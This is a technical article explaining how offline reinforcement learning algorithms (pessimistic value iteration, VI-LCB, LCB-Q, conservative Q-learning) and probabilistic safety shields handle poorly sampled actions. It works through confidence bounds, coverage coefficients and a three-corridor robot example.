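# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and in safety shields

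## Offline learning, shields and actions the data never tried

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot experiment and must learn to act well using only a fixed dataset of earlier decisions and their outcomes. This is attractive in medicine and driving, where large records exist and experiments by a half-trained program could hurt people. A safety shield also aims to prevent harm, by restricting a learner to actions that pass a check against a formal safety specification.

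Offline reinforcement learning and safety shields both have to handle actions that appear rarely or never in the data. The common approach is pessimism, which means acting on the worst value, or the worst safety probability, that is plausible given the data. Pessimism keeps the agent away from bad actions that only look good, but also from good actions with little data. The amount of data needed to avoid losing those good actions varies greatly between kinds of pessimism.

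### States, actions and counts

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition probability P(s′|s,a) that this action leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A state-action pair (s,a) is a state together with one action available in it. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

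The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies below 1. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The action value Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, the action value Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

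Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ]

The expectation E is over the possible next states s′. An agent that has Q* needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest value in each state. Anyone who has the rewards and transition probabilities can compute Q* by starting from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

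In offline reinforcement learning, the agent isn't given the transition probabilities. It has a dataset of transitions produced by some behavior policy, such as the habits of doctors or drivers whose decisions were recorded. If the pair (s,a) occurs N(s,a) times in the dataset, the natural estimate of P(s′|s,a) is the fraction of those occurrences that led to s′. For an untried pair, one with count zero, that fraction is 0/0, so the analyst has to substitute something else. Chi and colleagues use a uniform distribution over all states, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes a standard estimate that uses zeros, but neither convention is based on evidence about the action.

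Low counts matter mainly for pairs that a good policy visits. The behavior policy usually differs from the best one, so, as Chi and colleagues point out, pairs essential to the best policy may be rare in the data. The literature calls this mismatch distribution shift.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

Rarely tried actions do more harm than their poor estimates alone would, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show this in a problem with a single state and a single decision. Each observed reward for action a is the action's true mean plus random noise with variance 1, so the average over N(a) trials is an unbiased estimate of that mean, with variance 1/N(a).

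In a simple example, one action has a true mean of 0.5 and 100 trials, and nine others have a true mean of 0 and one trial each. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the largest of the nine single-trial estimates averages about 1.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses one of those nine about 96 percent of the time. With 100 trials of every action, it would do so in fewer than 1 case in 500.

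Jin and colleagues generalize this by decomposing a learned policy's loss relative to the best policy. The loss depends on how far the estimates underrate the best policy's actions and how far they overrate the learned policy's actions. (A further term, for imperfect optimization, causes no loss if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.) In the one-decision case, the underrating averages out to zero because the best action does not depend on the noise in the data. The overrating does not average out, because the agent chose its actions using estimates that contained those errors, and so favored actions whose errors happened to be large and positive. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the learned policy and the estimation error.

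In problems with many steps, the error also spreads to earlier states. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, moves its estimate of Q(s,a) toward a target, the observed reward plus γ times the maximum of Q(s′,a′) over all next actions a′. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this maximum can fall on an action that was never tried at s′ in the dataset. If that action's value is too high, the target and the estimate for the previous state will be too. With deterministic transitions and γ at 0.99, an overestimate of 1 can add about 0.9 to estimates ten steps earlier, even for actions that the dataset covers adequately.

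This gets worse in large problems, where the agent stores Q in a neural network instead of a table. The network extrapolates from the pairs it has seen, so it outputs a value for every pair, tried or untried. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a feedback loop that can follow, in which an inflated value raises the targets for nearby pairs. Because the network is smooth, raising the values of those pairs can raise the inflated value further. An agent that still interacts with its environment will sooner or later take the overrated action, get a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't collect the new reward it would need to do this.

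Such actions are usually called out-of-distribution. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) defines them as actions that the behavior policy has zero probability of taking in a given state. This is a little narrower than "untried". If a behavior policy takes an action once in a thousand visits to a state, a dataset with fifty visits will probably not include it, and the agent will see the same count of zero as for an action the policy never takes.

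### What a shield does

A shield restricts the learner's choices without changing its estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes shields built from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, next or until something else happens. The abstraction is a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. The shield can either give the learner a list of allowed actions before each choice, or let the learner choose and replace only unsafe actions.

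One example is a hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 liters. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liter flows out. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of maximum inflow and no outflow could bring it to 100. Usually some water would flow out and the tank would stay below its limit, but the shield blocks the action anyway because it has to allow for every course of events that the abstraction permits.

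Even a classical shield guards against the worst case, but only among environments consistent with an abstract model that an engineer has written down. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, within those limits, their shield blocks no action needlessly. For every action it blocks, there is an environment consistent with the model in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards.

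Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) generalize this property in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A shield allows a policy if it never changes the policy's choices. A permissive shield blocks little, and a maximally permissive one allows every safe policy. Classical shields are maximally permissive and guarantee complete safety, as long as "safe" means that the system never enters a bad state. But in environments with wind, slippery floors and faulty sensors, nearly every action carries some tiny risk, so a classical shield may block most of the agent's actions.

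A probabilistic shield allows a small risk of breaking its specification, which is typically "avoid unsafe states until the goal is reached". The threshold θ sets the largest accepted probability of a violation. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone near buildings, in wind that pushed it off course with a probability of 5 percent. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with θ at 0.03 or 0.05 than with θ at 0 or no shield. With θ at 0, the shield sent the drone the long way round a building. The shield had a correct model of the wind, so this detour came entirely from the strict specification rather than from missing data.

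A shield that tolerates risk also needs more information about the environment. When the specification must hold with certainty, the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) needs only the environment's graph, meaning which transitions are possible. A shield with θ above 0 needs the transition probabilities too, because it has to compare a probability with a threshold.

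Classical work on shields assumes that someone supplies the model, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that every guarantee is relative to that model. Galesloot and colleagues consider a complete safety model "generally unrealistic to assume" and compute their shield from a dataset, using a range for each transition probability. This raises the same difficulty as offline learning. The shield may block an action because it is dangerous or because there is too little data to show that it is safe.

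### Confidence intervals and the two errors

A confidence interval expresses how far an estimate from limited data may be off. It comes from a procedure that produces a range containing the true quantity with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is a failure probability that the analyst picks in advance. The simplest such procedure rests on Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent measurements of a quantity between 0 and 1, the true mean lies within the radius

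√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the observed average, with probability at least 1−δ. With δ at 0.05 the radius is about 0.43 for 10 measurements, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. Halving it takes four times the data. A single measurement gives a radius of 1.36, so the interval covers everything from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing. With no measurements there is no average to start from, and again everything from 0 to 1 remains possible.

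The formula depends only on N and δ, so ten identical outcomes get the same radius as ten scattered ones, even though a smaller radius would do for the identical ones. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that other methods can give tighter intervals. Their shield also needs many intervals to hold at once, so they divide the total failure probability among all the transitions in the model, which makes each interval wider.

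The pessimistic end of the interval is the lower one for rewards and the upper one for the probability of a violation. For rewards, this end is called the lower confidence bound. It is an estimate minus a penalty large enough that the true value lies above the bound with high probability.

An agent working from such intervals is more likely to trust a bad action if it acts on the optimistic end, and more likely to discard a good one if it acts on the pessimistic end. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a robust shield, which computes safety under the worst model within the intervals, and an optimistic shield, which uses the best. Trusting a bad action is the easier error to notice, because the agent takes the action and the results show the mistake. If the agent discards a good action, it never sees the results, and a fixed dataset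 adds no new evidence to correct the error.

Pessimism can be defended when the behavior policy was already close to the best one (the coefficient C* measures how close). The poorly covered actions are then mostly bad ones, and Chi and colleagues argue that neglecting them is acceptable. This defense does not apply to a dataset produced by mediocre decisions.

### A robot and three corridors

A small example lets us compare methods that otherwise look quite different. A robot at a junction chooses once among three corridors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a violation means the robot enters an unsafe state before reaching its goal.

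| Corridor | True reward | True violation probability | What the robot has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Exact knowledge of both |
| B | 1 | 0 | N trips, each with reward 1 and no violation |
| C | Unspecified | Unspecified | No trips |

The failure probability δ is 0.05 for each bound, and the violation threshold θ is also 0.05. Two bounds matter for B, one on its reward and one on its violation probability, and both hold with probability at least 0.90.

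Because the robot chooses only once, its return is just the reward of the corridor it takes, and no error can propagate back from later states. The example therefore isolates the question of how to treat a corridor with little data and one with none. B's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks when N is small, since a corridor where one trip in five ends in a violation would still produce ten clean trips about 11 percent of the time. C has no data, so it could be as good as B or it could end in a stairwell.

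The robot gets 0.5 less reward by taking A instead of B. B has the highest possible reward, so the robot loses nothing by avoiding C if it takes B, but it could lose up to 0.5 if it takes A.

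## How pessimistic value iteration penalizes poorly sampled actions

The simplest way to act on a lower confidence bound is to subtract a penalty from each estimated action value before comparing actions. Jin and colleagues do this inside value iteration, which computes action values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, and call the result pessimistic value iteration. Their episodes have a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, so the return is the sum of H rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent about to take step h can still collect at most H − h + 1.

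The algorithm works backward from the last step, after which every state is worth 0. For a finite table of states and actions, it does the following at each step h:

1. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities from the dataset and computes r̂(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) for each pair. The sum runs over all next states s′, and V̂ₕ₊₁ holds the state values from the step it has just finished.
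2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s,a).
3. It clips the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1, which gives Q̂ₕ(s,a).
4. In each state it picks the action with the highest Q̂ₕ(s,a) for the learned policy, and stores that highest value as V̂ₕ(s).

The only condition on the penalty is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Γₕ(s,a) is at least as large as the gap between the estimated backup and the true backup, for all pairs and all steps at once. The estimated backup is the number from line 1, and the true backup is the number that the true rewards and transition probabilities would give with the same V̂ₕ₊₁. For a table, Jin and colleagues' penalty for linear models reduces to β/√(N(s,a) + 1), where N(s,a) counts how often the pair occurs at step h. The factor β grows with H because an estimate of a long return can be further off than an estimate of a single reward.

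For an untried pair, the estimated backup in this version is 0 and the penalty is β, so the clipped value is 0, the lowest value possible because rewards are never negative. Other ways of filling in the missing estimate lead to the same result. Chi and colleagues, who assume that the agent knows the rewards, fill it in with a uniform distribution, so the estimate for an untried pair can be as high as 1/(1−γ). But their penalty for such a pair is slightly larger than 1/(1−γ), so clipping again gives 0.

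Pairs with a handful of trials often end up at 0 too. If a Hoeffding penalty must hold for 10,000 combinations of pair and step at once, with δ at 0.05, the penalty after six trials is larger than H, so the value is 0 even if all six outcomes were perfect. Low values also spread to earlier steps, so a well-sampled action that leads to a state where every action is untried is credited only with its own reward. If every action in a state has value 0, the values give no basis for choosing among them, and the algorithm may pick an untried one.

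### Why only the comparator's penalties count

The main guarantee is easiest to see for a single decision. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a one-line proof that they believe was already folklore. Let r(a) be the true mean reward of an action, r̂(a) its estimate and Γ(a) its penalty, and suppose that every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. If a* is the best action and â is the action with the highest lower confidence bound, then

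r(a*) − r(â) ≤ r(a*) − [r̂(â) − Γ(â)] ≤ r(a*) − [r̂(a*) − Γ(a*)] ≤ 2Γ(a*)

The first inequality holds because the true reward of â is at least its lower bound. The second holds because no action has a higher lower bound than â. The third holds because r̂(a*) is at most Γ(a*) below the true reward of a*, and the algorithm subtracts another Γ(a*). The final bound does not contain Γ(â), the penalty of the chosen action.

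For problems with many steps, the argument starts from Jin and colleagues' decomposition of the loss, given in the previous section. Let ιₕ(s,a) be the true backup minus Q̂ₕ(s,a), which is positive when the algorithm underrates a pair. The loss is the expected sum of ιₕ along the best policy's trajectory, minus the same expected sum along the learned policy's trajectory, plus the optimization term, which is at most 0 here.

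When the penalty meets its condition, ι always lies between 0 and 2Γ. It can't be negative, because the estimated backup exceeds the true one by at most Γ and the algorithm has subtracted Γ. (Raising a negative result to 0 does no harm here, since the true backup is at least 0.) It can't exceed 2Γ, because the estimated backup is at most Γ too low before the subtraction lowers it by another Γ. The learned policy's sum of ι is therefore at least 0, and since it enters with a minus sign, dropping it can only make the bound larger. What remains is

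loss ≤ 2 · E[ Γ₁(s₁,a₁) + Γ₂(s₂,a₂) + … + Γ_H(s_H,a_H) ]

where the expectation is over trajectories of the best policy.

The learned policy may well visit poorly covered state-action pairs, but the algorithm underestimates their value, so on average the agent earns at least as much as predicted. The agent can lose reward only if the penalties make a better policy look worse than it is, and the size of this underestimate depends on how well the data cover that policy.

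Without a penalty, the learned policy can favor any state-action pair whose value is overestimated, so a performance guarantee requires full coverage, meaning enough data on every pair that a policy could reach. With the penalty, the data only needs to cover the pairs that one good policy visits, and the algorithm doesn't need to know which policy that is. The learned policy can also do much better than the people who produced the data. If doctors gave a bad treatment 9,000 times and a good one 1,000 times, the guarantee depends on the 1,000 uses of the good treatment, not on how often the doctors chose the bad one.

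The bound holds for all comparator policies at once, not just the best one, because the optimization term is at most 0 against any policy. Each comparator has its own penalties, so a slightly worse policy that the data covers well can give a stronger guarantee than the best policy when the data covers it poorly.

### The robot's choice

For the robot at the junction, corridor A needs no penalty, because its reward of 0.5 is known exactly. The lower confidence bound for corridor B after N trips, all with reward 1, is

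1 − √( ln(40) / (2N) )

This value is 0.487 after seven trips, so the robot takes A, but it rises to 0.520 after eight, and the robot takes B. Corridor C has no trips and a value of 0, so the robot never takes it, however good it may be.

The robot loses 0.5 with fewer than eight trips and nothing with eight or more, but the guarantee is much weaker. With B as the comparator, it only limits the loss to twice the penalty, which at eight trips is 0.96, almost the whole range of rewards. With A as the comparator, the penalty is 0, so the robot does at least as well as A whenever the interval for B holds.

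The number of trips depends heavily on the margin between the corridors. If B's trips had averaged 0.6 instead of 1, the robot would have needed 185. The number also depends on how cautiously the analyst sets the penalty. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) divides δ among all the actions, which would raise the requirement from eight trips to ten. For problems with several states, its proofs use a penalty with a constant of 2,000, compared with 1/2 in Hoeffding's inequality. With that constant, the robot would stay with A until it had about 38,000 perfect trips through B. Constants this large make a proof easier, but using them on a dataset of ordinary size would mean discarding nearly all the data.

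### How much data is enough

The bound above is a sum of penalties, which doesn't tell us directly how large a dataset has to be. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with one number. Let d*(s,a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends at a pair, counting later steps for less:

d*(s,a) = (1−γ) · [ P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ·P(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ²·P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ]

Let μ(s,a) be the probability that a transition in the dataset comes from that pair. The coefficient C* is the largest ratio of the two:

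C* = max over (s,a) of d*(s,a) / μ(s,a)

If the best policy produced the data, C* is 1, its lowest possible value. In a problem with a single decision, C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data, so a best action that makes up a fifth of the dataset gives C* = 5. Pairs that the best policy never visits have d* = 0 and don't affect C*. Older theories used the largest such ratio over all policies, which is finite only if the data cover everything that any policy can reach.

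Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze a version of pessimistic value iteration for discounted problems, called VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds). With S states and n transitions in the dataset, its expected loss is at most of the order

√( S·C* / ((1−γ)⁵ · n) )

apart from logarithmic factors. The S and the C* follow from the comparator bound. A pair occurs about n·μ(s,a) times, and by the definition of C* this is at least n·d*(s,a)/C*. A penalty proportional to 1/√N(s,a), averaged over the best policy's time, is then at most √(C*/n) times the sum of √d*(s,a) over all pairs. A deterministic policy takes one action per state, so this sum has at most S terms that aren't zero, and it can't exceed √S. The number of actions drops out except inside a logarithm.

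The powers of 1/(1−γ) come from three sources. Each penalty scales with the largest possible return, 1/(1−γ), and the losses add up over about 1/(1−γ) steps. Together these contribute a fourth power to the required amount of data. The fifth power comes from splitting the dataset into about log(n)/(1−γ) parts, one for each round of value iteration, so that the estimates in a round are independent of the values from earlier rounds. Splitting increases the amount of data required, but it avoids a factor of S that the proof would otherwise need.

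To reach a loss of at most ε, VI-LCB thus needs on the order of S·C*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) transitions. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a number of transitions below which every algorithm fails on some problem. This bound contains the third power of 1/(1−γ) instead of the fifth, which makes it smaller by a factor of 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

Chi and colleagues present a version that closes this gap. It reuses the whole dataset in every round and replaces the Hoeffding penalty with one based on Bernstein's inequality, which takes into account how much the outcomes vary. The main part of the penalty is proportional to

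√( Var(V̂) / N(s,a) )

where Var(V̂) is the variance of the estimated value of the next state. If an action always leads to states of the same value, this part is 0 and only a smaller term proportional to 1/N(s,a) remains. This version needs S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions, apart from constants and logarithms. With fewer than a constant times that number, any algorithm has at least a 1 in 8 chance of losing more than ε on one of two specially built problems. For 100 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 1 out of a possible 100, the formula gives 200 million transitions, compared with 2 trillion for the fifth power.

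The amount of data required grows with the number of states S, whereas a full table of transition probabilities has S²·A entries for A actions. The algorithm only needs accurate values along one policy, so when the table is large enough, it can find a good policy with far too little data to estimate the transition probabilities reliably.

Pessimism also works without estimating the transition probabilities. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty inside the Q-learning update and call the algorithm LCB-Q. They study problems with H steps, where the transition probabilities can differ from step to step. LCB-Q needs H² times as much data as the lower bound, but a second version, which reduces the random variation in its updates, matches the lower bound when ε is at most 1/H. An earlier algorithm that estimated the transition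 probabilities matched it only when ε was at most 1/H^2.5. For H = 10, that limit is about 0.003 instead of 0.1.

| Algorithm | Setting | Transitions needed | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding penalty | Discounted | S·C*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | S·(C*−1)/((1−γ)³ε²) |
| VI-LCB, Bernstein penalty | Discounted | S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²) | S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²) |
| LCB-Q | H steps | H⁶·S·C*/ε² | H⁴·S·C*/ε² |
| LCB-Q with reduced variance, ε ≤ 1/H | H steps | H⁴·S·C*/ε² | H⁴·S·C*/ε² |

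*All entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The first row leaves out terms that matter only when C* is very close to 1.*

A weakness of all these formulas is that C* is a maximum, so a single state-action pair can determine it. Suppose the data cover the best policy perfectly in 100 states, except that one pair where the policy spends 0.1 percent of its time makes up only 0.001 percent of the data. C* is then 100, and the formulas require 100 times as much data as they would for C* = 1. Yet the sum of penalties along the best policy's trajectory barely changes, because the policy rarely visits that pair. As Shi and colleagues point out, Yin and Wang (2021) bound the loss using the full distributions of the best policy and the data rather than their worst ratio.

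Chi and colleagues mention a different refinement, which caps d*(s,a) at 1/S. A state-action pair where the best policy spends half its time then no longer needs a correspondingly large share of the data, and the upper bounds in their monograph still hold.

### When the best policy leaves the data

If the best policy takes an action that the behavior policy never takes, the ratio for that state-action pair has a zero in the denominator and C* is infinite. The formulas then give only the trivial guarantee that the loss can't exceed the largest possible return.

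The learned policy can still be good, because it can be compared with policies other than the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the same coefficient, C^π, for any policy π. For a single decision, they prove that the algorithm falls short of any covered action by at most the order of √(C^π/n), again up to a logarithmic factor. So when C* is infinite, the algorithm can still be compared with the best policy that the data cover, and the additional loss is the difference between that policy and the best one overall. In the robot's case, this difference is 0 because no corridor is better than B, but it would be 0.5 if B were closed and C gave a reward of 1.

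The best policy may also visit pairs that the data doesn't cover, but only rarely. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that C* can then refer to the covered pairs alone, with a separate term in the bound for the rest. If the best policy spends a share ξ of its time at uncovered pairs, they add at most ξ/(1−γ)² to the loss, by the derivation above. With γ at 0.99 and ξ at 0.001, that is 10 out of a possible 100. With ξ at 0.01 it is the full 100, so the bound is again uninformative.

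A dataset can lack some state-action pairs even when C* is finite. Even when the best policy produced the data, a state where it spends a thousandth of its time will be absent from about 37 percent of datasets with 1,000 independent transitions. The algorithm then has no data about that state. Rashidinejad and colleagues call this missing mass and show that, in problems where each episode is one decision in one of several states, it causes a loss of the order S·C*/n, which shrinks faster than the main term as the dataset grows.

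### Is pessimism the best rule?

Suppose the robot could choose only between corridors A and C, and its data would be the same whether C's reward was 1 or 0. A pessimistic robot takes A and gets 0.5 less than C would have given if C's reward is 1, while an optimistic robot takes C and gets 0.5 less than A would have given if C's reward is 0. A robot that tossed a coin would have a better worst case than either, because its expected loss is 0.25 whichever reward C has.

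Xiao and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They study single decisions in which every action has at least one trial, and compare rules that pick the action with the highest value of

r̂(a) + α/√N(a)

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 gives the neutral rule, which uses the plain averages. For fixed counts, every rule's loss in its worst environment is at least a constant times 1/√N_min, where N_min is the smallest count of any action. Every rule in the family achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the magnitude of α is no larger than the confidence interval requires. These rules are therefore all minimax optimal, which means that no other rule has a substantially better worst case.

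This is consistent with the results on C* because the two analyses allow different worst cases. With fixed counts, each rule has its own worst environment. The pessimistic rule does badly when the least-tried action is the best one, and the optimistic rule does badly when that action is poor. C* limits how rare the best action can be, which protects the pessimistic rule but not the others. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct problems in which the best action makes up more than 90 percent of the data and the neutral rule still loses almost 0.3, however large the dataset is. The pessimistic rule's loss in such problems shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

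Pessimism isn't always the best rule under C* either. In a single decision where the best action is known to make up more than half the data, copying the most frequent action gives an error that shrinks exponentially with n. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of penalty lets the pessimistic rule match this rate and also remain optimal when C* is larger. This exception disappears with two or more states. Copying the most frequent action can then go wrong in a fixed fraction of states however much data there is, while the pessimistic rule is optimal for every C*, up to logarithmic factors. For full Markov decision processes, they prove the same dependence on C* except in a narrow range just above 1, and conjecture that it holds there too.

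Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does nearly as well in every environment as the best rule for that environment. They take two environments that mirror each other, where the first action is better in the first environment and the second action is better in the second. A rule that favors the first action makes exponentially few mistakes in the first environment, and a rule that favors the second action does the same in the second. No single rule can match both, and the factor by which any single rule falls short grows without limit as data accumulate.

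To choose between the rules, Xiao and colleagues therefore weight the environments. They divide a rule's loss by the error a good estimator would make in predicting the best action's value, given which action is best. The pessimistic rule's worst ratio grows no faster than the square root of a logarithm of the dataset's size. For the optimistic and neutral rules, there are sequences of datasets on which the ratio exceeds that rate by an unlimited factor. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound of a similar form. For any algorithm, there is a problem where the loss divided by the uncertainty along the best policy's trajectory is at least a constant. Pessimistic value iteration comes within a factor of about β of this bound.

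Both criteria rank a rule highly if it does well when the data contain a lot of information about the best policy, even if it does badly when they don't. This is reasonable if the people who produced the data probably tried good actions often. Even if they chose at random which actions to try, pessimism usually has the advantage. Xiao and colleagues consider ten actions, a random five with unlimited data and the other five with one trial each. With a probability of at least 99.6 percent, their upper bound on the loss is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one. This compares bounds rather than actual losses, but in their simulations the pessimistic rule also did better in nearly all cases when the number of actions was large.

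An optimistic rule can do better when the behavior policy rarely tried the good actions. In two further simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues had the behavior policy try the best action, or the ten best, only a few times and the rest much more often. The optimistic rule outperformed the other two because it tends to select actions with little data, which here were the good ones.

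## How conservative Q-learning lowers the value of untried actions

Pessimistic value iteration relies on counts of how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. In many problems these counts provide very little information. A walking robot's joint angles, for example, vary continuously, so almost no state occurs twice and nearly every count is 0 or 1. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) propose a penalty that requires no counts. Their method, CQL, trains a neural network to fit the data while lowering the network's value estimates for actions that the learned policy takes more often than the behavior policy did.

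### The training objective and its penalty

Each round of CQL picks the Q-function that minimizes the sum of three terms:

1. α times the average of Q(s,a) over the states in the dataset, with the action a drawn from the learned policy
2. −α times the average of Q(s,a) over the state-action pairs in the dataset
3. ½ times the average of (Q(s,a) − target)² over the pairs in the dataset

The first term lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors, and the second raises the values of actions that the behavior policy took. The number α sets the strength of both. The third term is the ordinary Q-learning loss. Kumar and colleagues also analyze a simpler version without the second term.

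For a finite table, a short calculation gives the penalty that this objective implies. Let b(a|s) = N(s,a)/N(s) be the share of visits to s in which the behavior policy took a, and let π(a|s) be the learned policy's probability of taking it. Per visit to s, the parts of the sum that depend on Q(s,a) are

α·π(a|s)·Q(s,a) − α·b(a|s)·Q(s,a) + ½·b(a|s)·(Q(s,a) − T)²

where T is the pair's average target. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s,a) to zero gives

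Q(s,a) = T − α · ( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 )

Without the second term of the objective, the "−1" disappears and the penalty is α·π(a|s)/b(a|s).

Suppose the learned policy takes an action half the time. The penalty is 0 if the behavior policy also took it half the time, 4α if the behavior policy took it in 10 percent of visits, 49α at 1 percent, and 499α at 0.1 percent. If the behavior policy took it in 80 percent of visits, the action gets a bonus of 0.375α, because the learned policy takes it less often than the behavior policy did.

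For an untried action, b(a|s) is 0 and the dataset has no target, so the squared term vanishes and only α·π(a|s)·Q(s,a) remains. Minimizing the objective can make this term arbitrarily negative. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that the objective is therefore unbounded, and that with continuous actions there are always some that the data lack. In practice, a neural network limits the fall, because lowering the value of an untried action also lowers the values of similar recorded actions, which the squared term penalizes. How far the value falls then depends on the network and the length of training, and only indirectly on evidence about the action. *RankQ* (2026) describes how, with enough offline training, the values of untried actions can drop very far, especially if many of the recorded attempts failed.

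In most experiments, Kumar and colleagues replace the first average with log Σ exp Q(s,a), where the sum runs over all actions. This is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so the downward push falls mainly on the actions that currently have the highest values. The push on an untried action weakens as its value drops, but never becomes upward.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove two kinds of lower bound for a fixed policy. Without the second term of the objective, the learned Q(s,a) is below the policy's true action value for every action in every state of the dataset. Adding this term guarantees only that the average of the learned values under the policy is below the policy's true value in each of those states, so some individual values may be too high. The weaker bound is enough to prevent overestimating the policy's value, and it allows a smaller penalty.

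Both bounds hold with high probability if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. For the full objective, the average penalty in a state is α·D(s), where

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 ) = Σ ( π(a|s) − b(a|s) )² / b(a|s)

and both sums run over actions. The second form shows that D(s) is never negative and is 0 only if the two policies agree in that state. The condition on α is that α·D(s) must be at least as large as a bound on the sampling error, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. If there were no sampling error, any positive α would do. But if the learned policy is nearly identical to the behavior policy, D(s) is close to 0 and the required α grows without limit, a difficulty that another NeurIPS reviewer raised.

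The derivation also assumes that the behavior policy took every action at least once in every state in the dataset. The theorems for finite tables therefore do not cover untried actions, which the method was designed to handle. Kumar and colleagues extend the bounds to linear models and a restricted class of neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

In actual training, the policy changes along with the Q-function, and the lower bound then holds only if the policy changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues therefore give the policy a smaller learning rate than the Q-function.

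A lower bound alone is a weak guarantee because, as one reviewer observed, estimating every value as 0 would satisfy it whenever rewards are positive. The final paper adds a stronger guarantee that the learned policy's return is at most ζ below that of the behavior policy, which produced the data. This ζ is a sampling error minus the improvement the learned policy achieves in a model built from the data. It can be negative, and then the learned policy is provably better. But this guarantee holds only relative to the behavior policy, while the one for pessimistic value iteration holds relative to every well-covered policy.

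### Shares instead of counts

CQL's penalty depends on the fraction of visits to a state in which the behavior policy took an action. An action tried once in 10 visits and an action tried 1,000 times in 10,000 visits both have b(a|s) = 0.1, so CQL penalizes them equally. A penalty proportional to 1/√N(s,a) would be about 32 times smaller for the second action. If a state appears only once in the dataset, its single recorded action has b(a|s) = 1 and gets no penalty, even if its reward was high by chance.

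*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an "implicit, data-adaptive penalty". The penalty adapts to the mixture of actions in the data but, for a given α, not to the amount of data.

The robot at the junction shows what this means. Suppose its records contain trips through corridors A and B, with a tenth of them through B and each of those earning a reward of 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximizes the estimated return minus the average penalty. If q is the probability of taking B and b is B's share of the trips, that objective for a single decision is

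0.5 + 0.5q − α · (q − b)² / ( b(1−b) )

and its maximum lies at q = b + b(1−b)/(4α), or at 1 if this exceeds 1. With b = 0.1 and α = 1, the robot takes B only 12 percent of the time. Its expected reward is 0.56, compared with 0.55 for the behavior policy and 1 for always taking B. With α = 0.1 it takes B about a third of the time, and it always takes B only if α is at most 0.025. The number of trips appears nowhere in the formula, so 10,000 perfect trips through B out of 100,000 lead to the same policy as 10 out of 100. Pessimistic value iteration takes B after eight trips, whatever their share. Neither method ever takes C, since any probability of taking an untried corridor incurs an unlimited penalty under CQL.

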